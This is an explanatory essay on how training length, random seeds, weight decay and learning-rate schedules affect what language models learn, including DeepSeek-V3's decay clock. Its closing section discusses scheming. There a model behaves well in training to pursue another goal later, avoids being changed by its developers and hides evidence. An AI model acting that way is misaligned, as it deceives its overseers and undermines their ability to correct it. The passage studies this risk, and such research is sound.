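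Once the training loss had converged, every run on the original data scored 0 percent on the separating questions, which means that all of them followed the word-order rule. With further training, some runs moved to the grammatical rule and stayed there, while in others accuracy swung widely up and down. Comparing the runs when the loss had just converged would have shown no effect of the seed, even off-distribution, although the seed did affect the finished networks.

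To measure the swings, Qin and colleagues recorded accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the changes:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left|\mathrm{Acc}_t-\mathrm{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

Here *T* is the set of about 150 checkpoints. A run that climbs once from 0 to 100 percent and stays there scores less than 0.01, while one that moves by 20 points between each checkpoint and the next scores 0.2. The stable runs nearly always ended at 0 or 100 percent. When 10 percent of the copying examples were of the simpler kind, some stable runs ended at 0 percent and others at 100, so the rule a network followed depended on the seed. Mixed data also produced more unstable runs. Some were still swinging when training ended, although the learning rate had fallen throughout.

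A network can also be stable without learning either rule. When the copying examples used only one or a few sentence structures, networks applied the grammatical rule to similar structures and guessed on the rest. Training was least stable with a medium variety of structures, and with a large variety, most runs learned a general rule.

In these experiments, longer training often erased the early rule but did not lead all the runs to the same rule. The seeds changed the starting weights and the data order together, so the results can't separate their effects. They do show that the data can set up a lasting competition between rules, in which case a longer run only gives the network more chances to switch rules, in either direction.

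### A general skill that fades

Late training can also remove an ability that developers want to keep, such as in-context learning. This is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that it can appear early in training and then fade.

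Each prompt gave their 12-layer Transformers eight labeled pictures of handwritten characters and a ninth to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could copy the label from the prompt. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could also memorize the labels in its weights. To tell the strategies apart, the researchers tested the networks with labels of 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt, which made memorized labels useless.

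An earlier study of the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still improving. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. Accuracy on the relabeled prompts rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. The decline was about as steep in deep networks as in shallow ones, but it was slower in wider networks and when there were more kinds of character to memorize. It came much later when some characters were far more common than others, as some words are in natural language, but an extreme imbalance kept in-context learning from appearing at all.

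L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights that is the basis of weight decay, seemed to stop the fading within the training steps Singh and colleagues tested. In grokking, it usually does the reverse and helps remove the early solution. The two results are compatible if copying from the prompt needs smaller weights than memorizing thousands of labels, which is how Singh and colleagues interpret their result. Applying weight decay only to the attention layers did not prevent the fading, but applying it to the image encoder or to the layers thought to store facts reduced it. When the penalty was too strong, the fading returned and the network also failed to memorize the labels.

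The strategy that replaces in-context learning relies on both memory and the prompt. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a two-layer Transformer that was given two labeled pictures of characters before the one it had to label. By the end of training, the network had memorized each character's label, but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt, even beside the wrong picture. When the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt, the network gave the label beside the matching picture early in training, but the memorized label by the end. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

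The late strategy reused much of the early one. When the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions of the network, each version behaved almost exactly as it had with its own second layer, except at the very start of training. The second layer's function had hardly changed, and the switch between strategies happened in the first layer.

### Why one strategy gives way to another

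A small mathematical model in the follow-up study explains when the early strategy should survive. In simplified form, its loss is

$$L=(L_{\text{prompt}}+\mu)\,L_{\text{hybrid}}+\alpha C$$

*L*<sub>prompt</sub> and *L*<sub>hybrid</sub> measure how far the network is from fully learning each strategy. *C* is a penalty for having both at once, α sets its strength, and μ is the prompt strategy's disadvantage. If μ is zero, fully learning either strategy brings the first term to zero, so the one the network learns faster can persist. If μ is positive, a perfect prompt strategy still leaves a loss of μ*L*<sub>hybrid</sub>, so gradient descent keeps building the hybrid until it takes over.

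The handicap probably arises because the network has to match two different pictures of the same character. The researchers removed it by putting the exact picture to be labeled into the prompt. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. The 12-layer result is weaker evidence, because even without this change, in-context learning had not completely faded in that network by the end of training.

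Here the early strategy fits the data slightly worse than the later one, although its high accuracy makes it look like a complete solution. If training runs long enough, minimizing the loss replaces it without a regularizer. A regularizer is needed only to choose between strategies that fit equally well.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether earlier training affects a network's final behavior. They first trained a network on prompts that only the hybrid strategy could solve, then switched to the ordinary data at various points. In-context learning appeared briefly and faded when the switch came early, and never appeared when it came late. The network ended with the hybrid strategy in both cases, which is evidence that its final off-distribution behavior does not depend on having passed through in-context learning.

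The earlier strategy may still leave an internal trace. The final second layer from an ordinary run could help a new network learn the prompt strategy quickly, while second layers from the hybrid-only run could do this only if taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. But the two runs trained on different data throughout, so the difference may come from the data rather than the earlier strategy.

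### Long training without a general rule

Some networks never learn the general rule, even after very long training. Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, trained Transformers on single-digit addition and subtraction but left out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. A model with about 1,460 weights solved all four. A model with 5,260 weights solved a couple of the missing additions early in training but later got them wrong. The largest model, with 10.6 million weights, solved none, even after 1.5 million steps.

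Barron and White take this as evidence that memorization is a stable solution rather than a stage on the way to a rule. But weight decay may have had little effect, even over 1.5 million steps. In the standard settings for the largest model, λ was 0.1 and the learning rate fell from 0.00001 to a tenth of that. If the long run used the same settings, its decay clock (λ times the summed learning rate) reached at most 1.5. If the learning rate also fell as early as it did in the shorter runs, the clock reached only about 0.16, enough to shrink an unopposed weight by 15 percent. In the image classifiers of Das and colleagues, most of an early difference remained at a clock of 0.94. The experiment shows that 1.5 million steps can be too few to replace memorization with a rule, but it doesn't show that the memorized solution would last forever.

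Even when accuracy does jump late, the network may not have learned the intended method. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers on invented facts and on questions that join two of them, such as when a certain person's wife was born. Some facts appeared only on their own during training, and the researchers later tested the network on joined questions about these facts. The network had fitted its training examples by about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, its middle layers began to represent the linking person (here, the wife) for the test questions, but its answers to them became reliable only after a million steps.

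Adding training questions that used each of these facts in both positions shortened the process by 700,000 steps, to 300,000. The network apparently used the same method, since it still found the linking person first. When He and colleagues added such questions for only the second position, test accuracy again rose late, as in grokking, but the linking person did not appear in the middle layers. This network later failed to combine newly learned facts with old ones. The networks that did represent the linking person could combine them when the new fact came first in the chain, but not when it came second.

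This tests the internal algorithm, and it exposes a weakness in arguments based on late jumps in accuracy. Two networks can both appear to have grokked and agree on the original test questions, yet respond differently when they learn something new. The networks in He and colleagues' study differed because of their data, so this is not a trajectory effect, but a trajectory effect of the same kind would be just as hard to detect from accuracy alone. The study covers only Transformers that use the same weights in successive layers, and ordinary Transformers have much more trouble combining facts in this way.

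### Claims of grokking in pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Models usually train on most of this text only once, so there is no clear point when they have fitted the training data and could begin to replace a memorized solution.

Two papers nonetheless report something like grokking in language-model pretraining. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) describes it in models trained with close to one pass over their data, and finds that it happens at different times for different groups of data. A single curve for the whole dataset would average out these changes. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They separated pairs whose critical phrase had appeared in the training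 text during a chosen period from pairs whose phrase had not. For five grammatical phenomena, the models did well on the second group only after a delay. During the delay, the models' internal activity also became more predictive of which sentences are acceptable.

These findings are evidence that generalization can lag behind exposure during pretraining, but they don't show that a new mechanism replaces an earlier one. A model might handle familiar phrases first and then extend the same method to new ones. In arithmetic, the evidence for replacement is that researchers observed one mechanism shrink while another took over its function. Late improvement on unfamiliar phrases is consistent with replacement, but also with gradual learning of a harder skill.

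*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) is more skeptical about grokking in general, noting that in typical large-scale training, test performance closely follows training performance. This is a good reason to doubt that large models spend long periods with a memorized solution that fails on ordinary text, but a weaker reason to expect no late changes in their behavior on text unlike the training data. In structural grokking, test accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences followed training accuracy, and the rule the model used still changed.

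### Whether runs grow more alike

The most direct evidence from pretraining comes from repeating the same run with different seeds. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new language models. Adding five existing models gave them ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and covered about 300 billion tokens.

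Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the seeds at each size to compare the probabilities that the models gave to the next token. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

where *p* and *p*′ are the two models' probabilities for each possible token *s*. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If one model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two tokens and the other splits it 60 to 40, the divergence is about 0.23 nats.

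For the first 16 steps, the models gave nearly equal probability to every token. They then converged sharply until about step 256, because all of them were learning how common each token is and mostly ignoring the context. From then until about step 2,000 they diverged, as each began to use context in its own way. After that they slowly converged again. The loss fell throughout, so the models were getting better at the same task even while they were diverging.

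The final convergence was faster in the larger models. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had been at the start, when they agreed only because none had learned anything yet. After training, the models agreed closely on common tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", but were further apart on rare tokens than they had been before training. Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when they tested the models on choosing between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

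In the comparison on ordinary text, which tests behavior on the training distribution, longer training does seem to reduce differences between the larger models. The cause may be new data rather than a regularizer removing the effects of early training. Each new batch contains text the model has not seen, and this text narrows down which predictions fit. Two models that both approach the true probabilities must also approach each other. Common words get far more of this correction than rare ones, which matches the results. A falling learning rate may also contribute by reducing the random variation that training noise adds to each run.

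Agreement on exam-style questions looks less encouraging. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_c}{1-p_c}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, probably because the barely trained models were all choosing the same wrong answers. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there for the remaining 130,000-plus steps, although each model's own answers became steadily more settled. For questions with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models agree about 62 percent of the time.

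Average accuracy was nevertheless much the same across seeds, except in two of the ten largest models, whose loss had jumped during training and whose final accuracy was clearly lower. Statistics of their weights had begun to look unusual long before their accuracy fell. But the researchers could not reliably predict final accuracy from these statistics until step 120,000, when most of the run was over.

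The two studies can both be right, because kappa depends only on the chosen answer, while the divergence depends on every probability. Two models' probabilities can move closer together while the models still choose different answers to a question that neither is sure about. The questions also differ from ordinary text. These results don't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from early training, because every run received its data in its own order until the end, and this late randomness could have caused some of it.

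Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, found that such differences can show up in ordinary writing. When models were trained on exactly the same data, a reader with the right tools could tell which one had written a text, in some cases even when only the random seed differed. This difference in behavior lasts, but it too could have arisen at any point in training.

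### What remains of the random start

To show that a difference was present before training, researchers have to compare a trained model with its own starting weights. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this, and *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains why it works. An untrained Transformer already favors some tokens over others. When Li, Tong and colleagues fed random strings of tokens to an untrained model with 1.2 billion weights, one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 was the top prediction for up to 10 percent of the strings. The favored token changed with the random seed.

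The bias arises because the layers push the internal representations of all inputs toward a common direction, which the starting weights determine. Training hides the initial bias toward one token, since the model has to learn real predictions, but some of the bias survives in the final internal layer. Li and colleagues picked out the parts of that layer that had responded most strongly before training, then checked whether these parts still responded similarly to the same random inputs afterward. After one pass through a collection of web text, the correlation with the model's own untrained responses was small, but consistently higher than the correlation with a model from another seed.

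They also ran a statistical test on 12-layer models trained from four seeds. The main test linked each trained model to its own starting weights, with *p*-values from about 0.0006 down to less than one in a billion. None of four comparisons with a different seed's starting weights reached the 0.01 threshold, even though all the models had trained on the same data in the same order. These runs therefore did not erase the trace of the starting weights, and their length is a lower bound on its forgetting time. The researchers tested models with 7 billion weights only to see whether the models could still be recognized after fine-tuning, which doesn't show that a trace of the random start survived pretraining.

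This evidence concerns internal structure, measured on inputs about as far from the training distribution as possible. Training on real text does little to correct a model's response to random strings, much as it does not correct an inactive neuron. If the test uses many random inputs, even a weak correlation can produce a very low *p*-value, which shows that the trace exists but doesn't measure its size. Two models could keep such fingerprints indefinitely and still give the same answers to any question a person would ask.

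## Whether frontier training runs last long enough

The models in the seed comparisons trained on about 300 billion tokens each. Developers now train the largest open models on 15 to 45 trillion tokens, or 50 to 150 times as many. But the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much of early training's effect has been erased, because the learning rate, weight decay and batch size determine how fast that effect fades.

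### Why efficient training stops early

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated the best balance for language models. They recommended training a very large model and stopping while its loss was still about 10 percent above the level it would eventually reach, because large models learn more from each token.

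Hoffmann and colleagues revised this advice in 2022 in favor of more data. They described the loss of a model with *N* weights after *D* tokens as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that remains because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having too few weights, and the third is the cost of having too little data. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest when

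$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

With their fitted exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an efficient run ends with about 1.2 times as much loss from limited data (the third term) as from limited model size. The same model could therefore always reduce its loss further by training on more data. Doubling the data would cut the third term by 18 percent, but using part of the extra computation for a larger model would reduce the total loss more.

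In practice the rule came to about 20 tokens per parameter (another word for weight). Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that developers soon went far beyond it. Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter. This overtraining wastes computation during training, but a small model costs less to run.

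### Tokens per parameter in recent models

Small models have the highest ratios of training tokens to weights. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3 models of every size trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 3.7 billion weights that trained on 22 trillion tokens. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, trained on 11.2 trillion, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The 32-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025) had a much lower ratio.

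Most of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, networks that send each token through only a few of many parallel parts. Such a model has two ratios of training tokens to weights, one counting all its weights and one counting only the weights that each token uses. Hoffmann and colleagues based their rule on models that use every weight for every token, so it does not determine which ratio to compare with 20. The mixture-of-experts figures below come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *GLM-5* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) and *K2-Horizon*. The token counts leave out some of the shorter, later training stages.

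| Model | Tokens (trillions) | Weights (billions) | Weights used per token (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | over 35 | 4 | 4 | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 22 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5,900 | 5,900 |
| SmolLM3 | 11.2 | 3 | 3 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Qwen3-32B | over 35 | 32 | 32 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.9 | 32 | 32 | 180 | 180 |
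| AliceAI 80B | 17.5 | 80 | 3 | 220 | 5,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 45 | 552 | 16 | 82 | 2,800 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 25 | 121 | 12 | 210 | 2,100 |
| GLM-5 | 28.5 | 744 | 40 | 38 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 | 1,600 | 49 | 21 | 670 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 | 375 | 23 | 40 | 660 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | 671 | 37 | 22 | 400 |

Every model in the table trained far past the efficient stopping point if we count only the weights each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped almost exactly at that point if we count all their weights.

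Anthropic, OpenAI and Google generally do not publish how many weights their leading models have, how many tokens they were trained on, or what learning rates, batch sizes and weight decay were used. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate whether those models trained long enough to erase the effects of early training. Open models are the best available guide, but closed developers may use quite different settings.

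### One pass through the data

Training on thousands of tokens per parameter shows the network each example far less often than the long runs that produce grokking. The modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues went through its training set about 14,000 times before it finished grokking. The model in *No Second Run* (2026) trained on 11.8 trillion tokens drawn from 10.5 trillion unique ones, an average of 1.1 passes.

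When a model trains on fresh text, memorizing one example does little to lower the loss on the next batch, so the model is less likely to settle on a memorized solution. The gradient also never shrinks to zero, because each batch contains sentences the model has not seen, and even a perfect model could not predict them with certainty. The training noise therefore persists, as it does in Arditi and colleagues' copying task when the labels contain random errors.

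Training on new text can therefore correct an early difference in how the model predicts ordinary text, even without a regularizer. But if two rules make the same predictions on all the text, the text provides no evidence for one over the other.

Real corpora contain less new material than their token counts suggest. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens described in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, and some are rewrites of existing material. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers filtered out model-generated text that added little information, because they regard it as implicit duplication that may do harm over long runs. A model can therefore encounter the same fact or solution many times in a single pass through the data.

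### When text runs out

If developers run short of new text, they will have to reuse old text, and training will become more like the grokking experiments. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a small-scale case in which historical text was limited, so a model with 7.24 billion parameters was trained on about 2.6 passes through the corpus, totaling 140 billion tokens. That is 19 tokens per parameter, close to the old rule.

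Strong weight decay helps when a model trains repeatedly on the same data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) finds that such models eventually overfit, and that the best weight decay for them is 30 times the usual strength. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cut a measure of overfitting by about 70 percent, but it made the loss worse at every compute budget when models saw the data only once. Developers with plenty of text therefore have a reason to keep weight decay weak.

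At a given learning rate, 30 times the weight decay makes the early weights decay 30 times as fast. A shortage of text could thus lead developers to erase more of the early weights, though that isn't their aim. But they may stop training before the early weights are fully erased. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes that the ideal run with unlimited computation can take prohibitively many steps, because the steps must run one after another. Most of this evidence comes from models that use all their weights for every token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit more to repeated data, so the best settings for the largest models may differ.

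### How much of the starting weights survives

For a run with published settings, anyone can calculate how much of the random start remains in the weights. AdamW, the most common training method for language models, changes the weights at step *t* by

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t - \eta_t u_t$$

where *u* is the update that the method computes from recent gradients. Applying this rule *T* times gives

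$$w_T = \Big[\prod_{t}(1-\eta_t\lambda)\Big]w_0 \;-\; \sum_t \eta_t\Big[\prod_{s>t}(1-\eta_s\lambda)\Big]u_t$$

The first part is what remains of the starting weights. Each factor is very close to 1, so the product is approximately

$$\exp\!\Big(-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\Big)$$

The exponent is the decay clock that Das and colleagues used for image classifiers. The second part is a weighted sum of all the updates, with less weight on older ones. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) develops this view, treating the weights as a moving average of updates over roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps.

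DeepSeek-V3 used λ = 0.1 and sequences of about 4,000 tokens. Its batches grew from 3,072 to 15,360 sequences during the first 469 billion tokens and then stayed at about 63 million tokens. The report gives the learning rate for every stage, so the clock can be added up:

| Stage | Tokens (trillions) | Steps | Average learning rate | Added to the decay clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up and growing batches | 0.47 | about 15,000 | 0.00021 | 0.31 |
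| Constant rate | 9.53 | 151,500 | 0.00022 | 3.33 |
| Falling rate | 4.3 | 68,300 | 0.00012 | 0.83 |
| Low constant rate | 0.33 | 5,300 | 0.000022 | 0.012 |
| Lowest rate | 0.17 | 2,700 | 0.0000073 | 0.002 |

The total is about 4.5, and exp(−4.5) is about 0.011, so roughly 1 percent of each starting weight survived. The weights began with a typical size of 0.006, so the surviving part had a typical size of about 0.00007. The step count for the first stage is an estimate, because the report does not describe exactly how the batches grew, but other plausible counts barely change the result.

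By the same calculation, the first updates contribute little directly. Updates from the first trillion tokens carry about 0.7 percent of the total weight in the moving average, and those from the entire first half of training carry about 16 percent.

Other runs went much further. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached a clock of about 9, which leaves 0.01 percent of the starting weights in the matrices that had weight decay. Nemotron 3 Super reached about 39, which leaves one part in 10¹⁷, well below the rounding error of the computer's arithmetic. Its clock was higher than DeepSeek-V3's because it used 1.7 times as many tokens, batches 2.5 times smaller and a learning rate twice as high. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had nearly twice as many tokens as Nemotron 3 Super but less than a quarter of the clock, so a run with more tokens can still have less forgetting.

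The calculation does not apply to some weights. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. The training method also skips the embedding update for any token whose recent gradient is close to zero. A token that never occurred in the training data would therefore keep its exact random starting embedding, much as an inactive neuron keeps its starting direction.

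A longer run does not necessarily erase more of its early training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) explains that, under the moving-average view, the weight decay λ should be divided by *K* when a dataset becomes *K* times as large. If the learning rates and batch size stay the same, the number of steps also grows by a factor of *K*, so the total decay over the run is unchanged. A run ten times as long then keeps the same share of its starting weights. *Power Lines* (2025) examines how the best weight decay changes with the amount of data. The three runs calculated here all used λ = 0.1, despite their different lengths.

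### Comparing the runs with the clocks

By the standard of the image classifiers, DeepSeek-V3 trained long enough to erase most differences in the starting size of its weights. Das and colleagues found that accuracy differed by less than one percentage point after a decay clock of about 2.4, corrected for their falling learning rate. But the summed learning rate, which serves as the clock for adaptive methods, was about 45 in DeepSeek-V3, and the Adam runs that reached about 47 still showed a spread of 4.3 points. These comparisons are rough, because a given learning rate has a larger effect on a network with smaller weights.

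Replacing one solution with another can take longer. In Lyu and colleagues' multiplication-table experiment, the late jump came at a decay clock of about 10. DeepSeek-V3 would have stopped well before that point, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before it, and Nemotron 3 Super long after it. An ordinary network might switch sooner, because the experiment used enlarged starting weights, or later if weight decay only slightly favors the second solution.

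The time needed to cross barriers can't be estimated in the same way, because the height of the relevant barriers in a large language model is unknown. Large batches probably make them hard to cross. If a network could cross some barrier in about 150 steps (*e*⁵) at DeepSeek-V3's first batch size, then under the Arrhenius law for plain SGD, crossing it at the later, fivefold larger batch size would take *e*²⁵, or about 72 billion, steps. The law may not hold for AdamW, but the example shows how a difference in the first few thousand steps could determine which region a run stays in.

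### What the function may remember

The 1 percent figure for DeepSeek-V3 covers only the direct contribution of the starting weights. The indirect contribution can be much larger, because every later update depended on weights that earlier updates had shaped. An update in the last week of training can therefore carry information from the first day.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and its loss is (*w*² − 1)², which is lowest at *w* = 1 and *w* = −1. A run that starts at 0.1 moves up to about 1, and one that starts at −0.1 moves down to about −1. With mild weight decay and small steps, both stay there. Under the formula, after a decay clock of 4.5, the starting weight contributes only 0.001 of the final weight and the updates contribute the rest. But the starting weight determined the direction of the updates, and the two final weights will have opposite signs however long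 training lasts.

The matrices of Arditi and colleagues kept the sign of their determinant through a decay clock of 800, for the same reason. A long decay clock is therefore good evidence that training has removed the starting values and any differences that nothing sustains, but weak evidence about differences that the data or the network's structure keep renewing, such as a choice between two rules that both fit the text.

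### The falling learning rate as a freeze

Nearly all the forgetting in DeepSeek-V3 took place before the learning rate reached its lowest values. The last 500 billion tokens were 3.4 percent of the training data but accounted for only 0.3 percent of the run's cumulative weight decay. At the peak learning rate, weight decay would shrink a weight to 37 percent of its size in about 2.9 trillion tokens, with no gradient updates to oppose it. At the final rate, the same shrinkage would take 86 trillion tokens, almost six times the length of the run.

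The other kinds of forgetting slow down at least as much. The final learning rate was 30 times lower than the peak, so forgetting under adaptive methods also became 30 times slower per step, and forgetting through the noise of plain SGD would have become 900 times slower.

Yet the loss often falls quickly as the learning rate decreases. Smaller steps let the network settle closer to the bottom of the valley it is already in, and they shrink the random variation from training noise. A developer would therefore see the loss improve rapidly even though the slow removal of early differences had almost stopped.

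Developers can choose whether a network's weights freeze at the end of pretraining, because the freeze comes from lowering the learning rate. *Straight to Zero* argues for lowering the rate all the way to zero because this gives the best loss. All the K2-Horizon models except the smallest instead kept a constant rate through pretraining, so their weights kept changing at full speed for up to 22 trillion tokens. The developers averaged the last saved copies of each of these models to get some of the benefit of a falling rate. In the next stage, the rate fell to 10 percent of its peak, so the freeze came later.

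### Later stages change the target

Even a run with a constant learning rate doesn't approach a single limit, because developers keep changing what the model trains on. The developers of K2-Horizon switched its largest model to a new data mixture partway through pretraining. They then gave it about 1.9 trillion tokens of mid-training, which used more carefully selected data and longer documents. After that, they trained five copies with reinforcement learning, each in a different domain, merged them into one model and trained it further on demonstrations. GLM-5 went through three successive stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, for multi-step tasks and for general behavior.

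Each change of training stage can move the set of solutions with equal loss or alter which solution a regularizer favors. A model that was drifting slowly toward one solution may never reach it, because the next stage begins first. Developers can also deliberately preserve the results of earlier training across a long sequence of stages. GLM-5's developers, for example, trained it to imitate versions of itself from earlier stages so that it would not lose skills it had already learned.

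Weight decay has little effect in the later stages of training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning the base version of DeepSeek-V3 for two or three passes over a curated dataset, with a learning rate that fell from 0.00005 to 0.000005. If the weight-decay coefficient λ was still 0.1, even 10,000 steps would shrink a weight by less than 3 percent when gradients didn't counteract the decay. In a related reinforcement-learning experiment, the learning rate was 0.000002, and the same number of steps would shrink the weight by about 0.2 percent.

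These stages change behavior because they directly reward different outputs, and they may leave the rest of the network much as it was. The merging in *K2-Horizon* is indirect evidence of this. Averaging the weights of networks from different random starts usually gives a poor network, but the merged model kept most of what each of the five copies had gained, so the copies had probably stayed in the region of weight space where pretraining had left them.

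### Harder fine-tuning after overtraining

Longer pretraining can also change how a model responds to later training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a language model with about 1 billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily with more tokens. After fine-tuning on conversations, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on a test of instruction following than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a model with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is only about 430 tokens per weight.

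They traced the effect to growing sensitivity. In models with 15 to 90 million weights, random noise of a fixed size did more damage to the models that had trained longer, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a follow-up that shares several authors with the original study, express the damage as

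$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa$$

Here Δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. The same change does more harm in a sharp valley, where κ is large, than in a flat one.

The main cause may be the falling learning rate rather than the number of tokens, according to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026). In a simple valley with curvature *h*, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*h*, so the steps become unstable when *h* exceeds 2/η. A high learning rate therefore keeps the network out of very sharp valleys, and cutting the rate tenfold raises the limit on curvature tenfold. In SmolLM3, whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, sharpness remained flat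 until the rate began to fall and then rose steeply. The damage from fine-tuning increased at the same time.

Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The final learning rate also doesn't fully explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, because the longer runs were more sensitive even though all runs ended at a learning rate of zero. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates. Watts and colleagues separated the effect of training length from that of time at low learning rates by fixing the number of tokens at 192 billion and varying only the length of the final decay. Decaying the rate over the last 20 percent of training gave the best pretraining loss, while decaying it over the last 5 percent, the shortest decay they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning.

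Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, removed the decay entirely. Their models had a higher loss after pretraining, but after fine-tuning they scored better than the best models with decay, by 0.3 points at 1 billion weights and 1.1 points at 8 billion. The first margin is small, but the advantage also appeared when they added a mid-training stage and when they pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Watts and colleagues also found a late remedy. They took a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on 50 billion more with a method that favors flat valleys, which cut the damage from later training on mathematics by 31 percent.

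Overtrained models change too easily, and fine-tuning destroys abilities that pretraining had built. This differs from the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues described, in which pre-trained weights seemed too rigid to learn a new task well. None of these experiments compared runs with different early histories, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning an overtrained model also destroys more of its trajectory effects. If sharpness is the main cause of the fragility, developers could pretrain for longer at a constant learning rate, so that forgetting continues, without making the model more fragile in later stages.

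## Whether longer training would settle a model's goals

Two models can behave alike throughout training and still have different goals. The case that most worries AI safety researchers is scheming, also called deceptive alignment, in which a model performs well in training to serve some other goal later. For example, it might follow its developers' wishes so that they don't change it. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large business and has to choose someone to run it. Some candidates want to help, some only want to please the child, and the schemers want control of the business for their own purposes. The child can't tell them apart by how well they behave while applying.

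*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as an assumption that helps predict a model's behavior. A goal in this sense need not be a separate part of the network. If a model picks up such a goal early in training, the goal may be a trajectory effect like any other, and longer training may or may not remove it.

### Carlsmith's conditional

Carlsmith (2023), in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, considers the possibility that the order in which a model learns things doesn't matter. If training favors one kind of model strongly enough and can find a route to it, "enough training" will produce that kind of model regardless of what was learned first. Such a route may usually exist because a network has so many weights to adjust.

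Whether training favors a schemer or an honest model could depend on how simple the model's goal is and how much reasoning it has to do. A schemer can have a simpler goal, which is an advantage if training favors simplicity. But it also has to do extra reasoning, such as deciding to scheme, checking whether it is time to act on its real goal, and hiding evidence of its scheming.

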